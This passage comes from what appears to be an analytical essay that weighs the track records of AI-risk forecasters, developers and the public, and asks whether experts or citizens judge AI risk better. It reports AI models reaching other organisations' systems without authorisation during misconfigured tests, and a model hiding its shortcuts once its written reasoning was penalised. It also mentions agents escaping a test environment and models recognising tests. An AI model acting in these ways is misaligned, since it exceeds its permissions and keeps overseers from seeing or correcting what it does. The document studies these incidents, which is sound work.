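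As Garfinkel understands it, the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute originally set out to build AGI largely because its founders thought only a superintelligence could protect humanity from nanotechnology. They therefore wanted to build one quickly. Yudkowsky later concluded that his early plans had neglected how hard alignment would be, and he now thinks a rush to superintelligence is the most likely way for everyone to die. If the institute had been able to carry out its plan in 2000, a mistaken forecast about nanotechnology would have led it to take that risk.

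In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement with little computing power, using a few deep insights to write an AI that could rewrite its own code. Soon afterwards, the AI would be powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks developments over the next decade supported Hanson's view on that point, though Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand that now looks like a dead end.

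Garfinkel admitted that he had picked unfavourable examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance he would later want to correct something in the essay. He considered the selection fair because Yudkowsky was so widely respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that most people with cleaner records have made none. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight, since many others had moved towards it over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered that original thinkers aren't necessarily good at estimating probabilities. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, added that people need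 the probabilities if they have to make decisions now.

Ngo thought that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were double what they should be, the error would rarely change a decision about which alignment research to fund. The same error could easily change a decision to impose a settlement. In the earlier example with a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe during deliberation, imposers with only a 5 per cent chance of success did better than the broad procedure. If the true chance of catastrophe is half as high, they need a chance of success above 47 per cent to do better.

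### Early warnings that held up

Other reassessments are more favourable to the early writers. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment in 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's institute, asked Anthropic's model Claude how well four early documents on AI risk had held up. By his summary, Claude judged that a paper Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* were both mostly right about the shape of the problem but mostly wrong about the shape of the technology. A third document, a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, predicted that AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Claude found that some of the tendencies Omohundro described had since appeared in AIs very different from those he imagined.

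The fourth document recorded a 2013 conversation that included Yudkowsky and Amodei. Claude judged Yudkowsky to be both the most mistaken and the most far-sighted participant. Muehlhauser did not check any of these assessments, and Amodei now runs the company that makes Claude, so they are fairly weak evidence.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits he was wrong to dismiss concerns about AI as speculative. He did so in an article he wrote as a journalist in 2015, after attending a conference where many people were worried about AI. He had assumed that mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for the danger if it were real. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had believed.

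Matthews also points to some accurate numerical forecasts. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual figure was on course for $650 to $700 billion. But Matthews works for a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, and he mostly names people whose bets succeeded. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological enthusiasts whose speculation went badly wrong.

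### Dates for human-level AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, an influential model that forecast human-level AI around the 2050s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when developers would be able to afford it. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) why that forecast now looks about twenty years too late, although most of Cotra's assumptions have held up well.

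Cotra's largest error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the improvement was about 200 per cent. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra projected that effective computing power, which takes account of better algorithms, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one.

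Cotra based her figure mainly on one paper about image recognition, and she told readers that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this weakness but mentioned it almost in passing. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. That hasn't happened, though he seems to have been right that Cotra's dates were too late.

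Alexander concludes that uncertainty is no reason to relax, because an unreliable forecast may be too reassuring. Cotra's model, for example, gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now think most likely.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has moved its AGI forecasts both earlier and later. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the years by which two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought AGI had an even chance of arriving.

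| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecast dates later during 2025, partly because progress was slower than in their AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

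Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's estimate for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier and said they felt somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

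Less than three months later, they changed their minds substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4 per cent.

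*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many other people revised their dates because of the same assessment. Few of them could check it properly, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Forecasters also influence each other directly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that the very fast progress he had thought plausible for 2025 had not happened. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 that August, he cited a conversation with Greenblatt. Forecasters' errors are therefore unlikely to be independent.

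### Short-range forecasts and a sceptic's record

Forecasts for a single year are easier to check. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed 421 people's predictions about AI in 2025. Most of them were fairly new to the field, and three quarters thought human-level AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

Their median forecasts for benchmark scores were mostly good. They expected the best model to score 40 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7. They were further off on cybersecurity puzzles, where they expected 62 per cent and the best score was 82.

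They were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2 per cent, and the actual figure was about 0.6 per cent.

The median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. One such result does not discredit a 30 per cent forecast, but many forecasters had said they did not expect models to give much help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI notes that another study found a similar mistake among superforecasters and biology experts. So even people unusually worried about AI could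 underestimate a particular danger.

Sceptics have made mistakes too. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines the predictions of the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. He also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should have been fired, but Gemini reached 750 million users.

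Luu adds that Zitron repeatedly argued in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not improve much further, for fundamental reasons. To avoid choosing only the worst predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, then removed the untestable ones. This is better than picking examples by hand, although ChatGPT may have chosen the most quotable claims. Luu had earlier reviewed well-known futurists, many of whom expected technology to advance much faster than it did, and found that they were generally wrong too.

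### Developers' judgements of their own systems

Developers misjudge their own models, even though they know more about them than anyone else. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

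METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic reached the correct conclusion partly for the wrong reasons, and its methods could fail as models improve. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

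In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

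Anthropic also missed an incident that had already happened. In July 2026 it announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff noticed only in August, while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

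*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google engineers meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it worked much better than it did. Google noticed the problem and cites it as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

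### Which mistakes would have done the most harm

AI risk thinkers and developers have erred in both directions about timing, mechanism and danger. Nobody has built AGI yet, so the table's verdicts on forecasts of its arrival are based on the evidence available in late 2026.

| Kind of mistake | Too alarmed, or expected too much too soon | Not alarmed enough, or expected too little |
|---|---|---|
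| Timing | Yudkowsky on nanotechnology by 2010 and superhuman AI by 2020 | Cotra on the 2050s; Kokotajlo and Lifland in January 2026 |
| Mechanism | Yudkowsky on a small team with little computing power | Zitron on fundamental limits to language models |
| Danger | Yudkowsky on extinction from nanotechnology | Many forecasters on help with biological weapons; Anthropic on its early warning threshold, if METR's suspicion is right |

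A planner therefore can't correct for experts' errors by assuming that the danger is always smaller, or always larger, than they think. The mistakes about remedies were more consistent. Yudkowsky's institute and Google's engineers each chose a measure that would have worked less well than intended.

Mistakes about timing can favour either side of the argument. Imposing a halt in 2005 because superhuman AI seemed imminent would have delayed useful technology for years. But someone who trusted Cotra's dates in 2020 might have started a thirty-year negotiation that would finish too late. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's estimate left almost five years for an agreement, about the most Belfield thought two states would need. By November, his estimate left roughly one year. A mistaken date does less damage if a settlement expires or governments review it regularly.

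A mistake about how AI develops could make a lasting settlement useless. If a government had designed one in 2008 around Yudkowsky's basement scenario, it would probably have tried to monitor programmers and restrict the publication of ideas. It would have paid little attention to large data centres, which turned out to be necessary for the most capable models and are much easier to inspect.

Underestimating a danger would lead to rules that are too weak, a particular concern if developers write their own rules. Anthropic's errors did not cause a catastrophe, but METR's reviewers attribute this mostly to the models' limited abilities.

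The worst mistakes are likely to be drastic remedies based on a confident but false forecast. Luu recalls the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who in 1967 wanted to end emergency food aid to India because he thought its situation was hopeless. Ehrlich later wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980, but its food production then rose enormously. If donors had taken his advice, they might well have caused the famine he predicted. Yudkowsky's early plan to build superintelligence as a defence against nanotechnology was similar. Neither man had the power to impose his remedy, which limited the harm.

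### More participants or less confidence

A mixed record lowers *p*, but the case for inclusion depends on how *p* compares with *q*, the broad procedure's chance of choosing well. Matthews's story is a reason not to assume that a larger group would do better. In 2015 a small community took advanced AI seriously, while most computer scientists, businesses and journalists did not. If all of them had voted on whether governments should prepare for it, the majority would probably have been wrong.

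The record gives more support to adding a few well-informed critics. Nostalgebraist noticed the weak number in Cotra's model, and Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing to share transcripts with METR. Suppose a company wrongly judges a model safe 10 per cent of the time. A reviewer who catches half of these mistakes cuts the rate to 5 per cent, and a second who independently catches half of the rest cuts it to 2.5 per cent. A million people who read only a redacted report might catch very few more, because they would first need access to the evidence.

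Becoming less confident can also change what an imposer should do, but this depends on what they become less confident about. Suppose an imposer has a 70 per cent chance of choosing well, the broad procedure has an 80 per cent chance, and the imposer is initially certain that *d*, the chance of catastrophe during deliberation, is 95 per cent. They then learn about Yudkowsky's record and decide that 5 per cent is equally plausible, so they should use the average, 50 per cent. The broad procedure's expected score rises from 0.04 to 0.4, which is still below the 0.7 for imposing.

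If they also apply the lesson to themselves and put their own chance of choosing well at only 35 per cent, waiting becomes the better choice, provided the broad procedure keeps its 80 per cent chance. That chance should fall too if the procedure's members would rely on the same forecasts and risk reports. If it fell below 70 per cent, imposing would again be the better choice.

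## Whether the public misjudges AI risk more than elites do

An inclusive procedure gives influence to many people who know far less about AI than the specialists an imposer would consult. If ordinary people also judge AI's risks much worse, *q*, the broad procedure's chance of choosing well, could fall below *p*. Researchers have put the same questions to AI experts, the public and *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

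### How each group scored in a forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Three questions concerned test scores, and a fourth concerned when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Across the four questions, experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the Olympiad result, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent. If either group had voted in 2022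 on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard by July 2025, the majority would almost certainly have been wrong, so neither met the jury theorem's competence condition on that question.

This is a reason to listen to specialists about how fast AI will improve, but a weaker one than it seems. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and were less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and for AI that turned out to be correct. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

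Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about as far as the 3rd percentile is below the 50th. They were presumably the college graduates in a survey that Bridget Williams describes, which the organisers ran alongside the tournament and which drew largely on people from the UK and the US. A less educated sample might have scored even lower. Someone who wanted to impose an AI settlement could reasonably cite this result against deciding factual questions about AI by opinion poll.

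Groups are more accurate than their members, though. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If taking the median helped the public as much, the public's median forecast would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant's forecast.

The gap looks smaller in a study of forecasts on more general subjects. *ForecastBench* (2024) recruited 500 lay people online, who each spent about an hour on 20 questions. Its 39 superforecasters had nine days and could read each other's reasoning for roughly the second half. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports the accuracy of each group's median forecast on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50 per cent every time earns 0.25. The public scored 0.145 and the superforecasters 0.111. Always giving 62 per cent to the correct answer would earn about the same score as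 the public, and always giving 67 per cent would match the superforecasters. A crowd of about 49 lay people per question came fairly close to a team of about eight superforecasters who had far more time.

Both results support pooling judgements, but a few dozen people seem to be enough for that.

Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks such as extinction. A good record on questions such as benchmark scores doesn't entitle either worried people or sceptics to decide how likely AI is to kill everyone. This weakens the case for giving the decision to whichever group has forecast best so far, but it is no reason to trust the public more.

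Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The people most convinced of the danger from AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they expected other people's forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were. Karger and colleagues think this is probably because people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. People who imposed an AI settlement after consulting only each other would be very prone to this bias.

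### How much a stated probability means

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, superforecasters at about 0.3 per cent, and several hundred members of the public at 2 per cent. The public's estimate lies between those of the two elite groups, so on these figures the public looks no worse than the elites.

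The researchers then showed the same members of the public the odds of eight or ten other unlikely events and asked again. Their median estimate fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than their first. When the researchers cut the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest odds still on it. They may have meant "very unlikely" rather than a specific number.

Nobody had tried this on the experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview, so their numbers may be fragile too. Basing a settlement on anyone's answer to this question would be unwise. A referendum or assembly would do better to ask people which of two risks worries them more.

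### Forecasts of a smaller disaster

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

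The public sample in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) was not random. For the first three waves, the researchers invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier online studies. To fill gaps, they then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. They weighted the answers to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party. The institute put the group's size at 1,400 when it launched the panel.

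Weighting cannot correct for every way in which people who like long forecasting surveys differ from other people, and they seem to be unusually optimistic about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the eighth wave, 42 per cent of the panel's public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In 2024 the Pew Research Center had polled a national sample, recruited through random home addresses, on a very similar question, and only 17 per cent expected a positive effect (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The experts in the two surveys hardly differed, at 57.5 and 56 per cent, so the wording probably does not explain the gap. A random sample of Americans might therefore have given the harm event a higher probability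 than 35 per cent.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 (tournament, 2022) | 3% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (panel, 2026) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US (panel, 2026) | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US (Pew, 2024) | 56% | not asked | 17% |
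| Share more concerned than excited (Pew, 2024) | 15% | not asked | 51% |

Members of the public on the panel also expect AI to improve more slowly than experts and superforecasters do. In the eighth wave, respondents forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 per cent success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public expected AI to manage three-hour tasks by the end of 2026. One of Anthropic's models passed that mark on 8 May, before the survey closed.

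The panel's experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. People who wrongly expect slow progress will therefore tend to underestimate the danger, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound.

Elites also disagree among themselves, so someone imposing a settlement could find respectable experts to support almost any level of alarm. *Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* reports that experts judged each of 24 kinds of risk more than 5 per cent likely to have catastrophic results, even with practical safeguards in place. But when O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, only 3 per cent named extinction or something similar as their greatest worry.

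### Why people can worry more and predict less

Polls consistently find the public more worried about AI than experts are. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that in June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February, 40 per cent expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent expected it to help. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 28 per cent of the British public thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Among the researchers they surveyed a year later, 9 per cent thought so.

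The public is gloomier about AI in general but gives a lower probability to a specific disaster. These views are compatible, partly because the harm event leaves out most of what people worry about. McClain and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the public was highly concerned about job losses and 57 per cent about people losing touch with each other, against 25 and 37 per cent of experts. AI could slowly put ten million people out of work without causing any single event that killed 50 people. The public and experts were about equally worried about false information and biased decisions.

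People also weigh risks against benefits, and experts see much larger benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 41 per cent of AI scientists thought AI had both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21 per cent of the public. Suppose an expert and a lay person both count a particular harm as a loss of 10 points. The expert puts its chance at 62 per cent but expects gains worth 20 points, for a net score of 13.8. The lay person puts the chance at 35 per cent but expects gains worth only 2 points, which gives −1.5. On these assumptions, the lay person is right to be less enthusiastic, even though they think the harm is less likely.

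Public concern about AI may also reflect distrust of those who control it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly. People can feel uneasy about depending on these institutions without expecting a particular accident.

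The psychologist Paul Slovic found the same pattern with older technologies. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that experts' judgments of risk closely followed annual deaths, while lay people also considered whether a danger was new, dreadful, hard to control or unfairly shared. Two of the lay groups he studied ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic did not attribute the difference to ignorance alone, because lay people could care about things that a count of deaths leaves out.

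AI has nearly all the features on Slovic's list. It is new, most people have no control over it, and a few companies collect much of the profit. If those imposing a settlement proved that the public had misjudged the number of likely deaths, they would have answered only part of the public's objection.

### The general dispute about elites and the public

The economist Bryan Caplan is much more critical of the public. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he compared what economists and ordinary Americans believed about the economy, and argued that the public's errors were systematic, so they would add up in an election instead of cancelling out. He found that most of the gap remained after adjusting for economists' higher incomes and different politics. His explanation was that a single vote almost never decides an election, so voters lose nothing by holding a comforting false belief.

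One of Caplan's examples was *make-work bias*, a tendency to see any saving of labour as a threat to jobs. He might well see it in Pew's June 2026 poll, in which 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But when people are asked for numerical forecasts, the public's answers are much more like the economists'. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median member of every group expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year and only a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work. The experts themselves expected around 10 million jobs to be lost by 2050 if AI progress was rapid. The evidence that the public is especially biased about AI and jobs is therefore weak.

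Caplan's point about incentives is harder to dismiss, and it applies more to a referendum on AI than to a small panel whose members know their votes count. It can also apply to elites, since an executive who holds a profitable but false belief may never suffer from the damage it does.

People who object to deferring to experts usually cite the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a study he ran over about two decades, which found that political experts predicted events worse than crude statistical extrapolation did. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters similarly failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend.

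However, Tetlock did not find that the average person forecasts well. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how he and Barbara Mellers entered a four-year US government tournament with online volunteers and beat even intelligence analysts by putting the most accurate 2 per cent of the volunteers in teams. Open recruitment found talent that official bodies had missed, which supports letting many people try. But a small elite ended up making the forecasts, and anyone imposing a settlement could hire the same people.

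The political scientist Joshua Kertzer questioned whether elites and the public differ much. In 2022 he combined parallel experiments on political leaders and ordinary citizens to see whether the same change in a scenario affected both groups equally. Only 19 of 162 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result held up in many further tests. This doesn't prove that the groups are alike, because leaders are hard to recruit and a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

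Kertzer also found that elites and the public held similar views on foreign policy once he allowed for their demographic differences. The economist Tyler Cowen concluded in *Are the elites worse than you think?* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) that elites argue more from their class and background than from their expertise, and that expertise is therefore less valuable than it appears.

Pew's figures allow a rough test of this for AI. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half of the experts had been women, the share of experts expecting a positive effect would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56. Among the public it was 17 per cent, so gender explains only 6 or 7 points of a 39-point gap. Income, education and employer may explain more. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in companies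 to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in business. But background is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the experts also know things about AI that the public does not.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether the public or the experts judge better depends on what they are judging. Specialists study factual questions such as how soon AI will be able to do a day's work unaided, and on that question the panel's public already appears to have underestimated the pace of progress. But an expert's knowledge of computing does not help to decide whether faster medical research is worth the loss of a familiar way of life, because the answer depends on what people value.

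*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found that experts and the public made similar forecasts but differed on policy. The experts strongly favoured narrow measures such as retraining, while the public also supported guaranteed jobs and a universal basic income. Better forecasts would not remove that disagreement. Some of it may be factual, because people can disagree about whether a job guarantee would work, but some of it is surely about how much security people deserve.

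Elites are bad at working out what the public values, so people who impose an AI settlement could fail to act on those values even if they tried. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, compared 3,765 American state politicians' beliefs about their constituents with what the constituents thought on nine issues. Politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* adds that people in general overestimate how much the public agrees with them. The head of an AI company has less reason to find out what the public thinks than elected politicians do, since politicians lose their jobs if they misread voters badly enough.

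Lay people also have local knowledge that experts lack, such as how a chatbot has changed their own child. In the panel's eighth wave, 67 per cent of the public and 68 per cent of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, but only 51 per cent of superforecasters did. The superforecasters' record of accurate forecasts on world politics may therefore not help them much with such questions.

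O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the habit of blaming public mistrust of a technology on ignorance. The researchers they surveyed and the British public chose the same three harms from a list as the most important: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups disagreed far more about the benefits. More than a third of the public saw no way AI would improve people's lives, compared with under 1 per cent of researchers. Some of the public were probably mistaken about the facts, but others may have meant that they did not want the improvements on offer.

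In February, 63 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly. People who expect few benefits from AI can prefer a slower pace even if they think disaster is unlikely. If the public underestimates the risk of disaster and its caution comes mostly from its values, correcting the estimate would make it more cautious. Its being badly informed would then be a reason to go even slower, so a developer who wanted to go faster could not use that as grounds for overruling the public.

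The public's weakness at forecasting also matters less if the procedure does not require the public to forecast. A legislature can commission forecasts from the same experts and superforecasters an imposer would use, take the median, and leave elected members to decide what risks are acceptable. The procedure's *q* would then fall only if members ignored the forecasts. Polls cannot measure how often they would, because most poll respondents have not spent days questioning experts, as members of a citizen panel do.

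### What data would settle the matter

A single disaster would be only weak evidence that experts judge AI risk better than the public does. The experts put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event before 2051 at 62 per cent and the public put it at 35 per cent, so such an event would favour the experts by odds of less than two to one. If ten independent questions with the same gap all resolved in the experts' favour, the odds would be about 300 to one. The panel asks enough questions to produce a record like that within a few years, and many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

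The panel would also need a random sample of the public, like Pew's, and every group would need to spend the same time on the surveys. In the first three waves, the median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, so some of the public's apparent poor judgement could be due to haste. The researchers could pay a random group of lay people to work for as long as the superforecasters do.

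Survey questions need careful wording even when experts answer them. *ForecastBench* and the tournament asked about events, but one of the panel's early questions asked forecasters to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The organisers reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the two are different and that many respondents probably misread the question too. The organisers later corrected the description.

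Researchers could also give experts and lay people the same forecast and ask which policy they prefer. If the groups still disagreed, the experts' greater accuracy would not entitle them to decide.

No data can show directly who is right about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for the subject in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, because results come slowly and short-term proxies for long-term events are hard to find. Researchers could still test whether the list of reference odds that greatly changed the public's answer would also change the answers of experts and superforecasters. If the experts' 3 per cent estimate also fell by a factor of thousands, those who would impose a settlement could no longer rely on it to justify acting alone.

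## Whether citizen panels catch errors that experts miss

Surveys mostly record what people think before they have studied AI. *Participatory technology assessment* gives a small group of lay citizens time to study a technology with experts' help, then asks them to judge it and the policy options for it. If such groups catch mistakes that specialists make, an inclusive procedure that used these groups would choose well more often than polls suggest.

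### How a consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed the best-known method of running citizen panels in the 1980s. American doctors had been holding "consensus conferences" to agree on medical treatments, and the Danes replaced the doctors with lay people.

The board found volunteers through newspaper advertisements, and later by writing to people at random. It chose about 14 of them, of varied ages, occupations, education levels and regions. Over two weekends the panel read briefing material, wrote the questions it wanted answered and helped choose the experts. The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. The experts answered the questions, and the panel cross-examined them and then withdrew to write a verdict. Experts could correct factual errors in the text but not change the panel's opinions.

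Supporters of these panels often run three claims together:

- Citizens notice hazards that experts have overlooked.
- Citizens correct the weight that experts give to effects everyone knows about.
- Citizens' conclusions change what decision-makers do.

Evidence that a citizen panel influenced a decision is not evidence that it caught an error experts had missed. After the first Danish conference, on gene technology in 1987, parliament left genetic research on animals out of a national research programme. The panel may well have influenced that decision, but specialists already knew about the concerns the panel raised.

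### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

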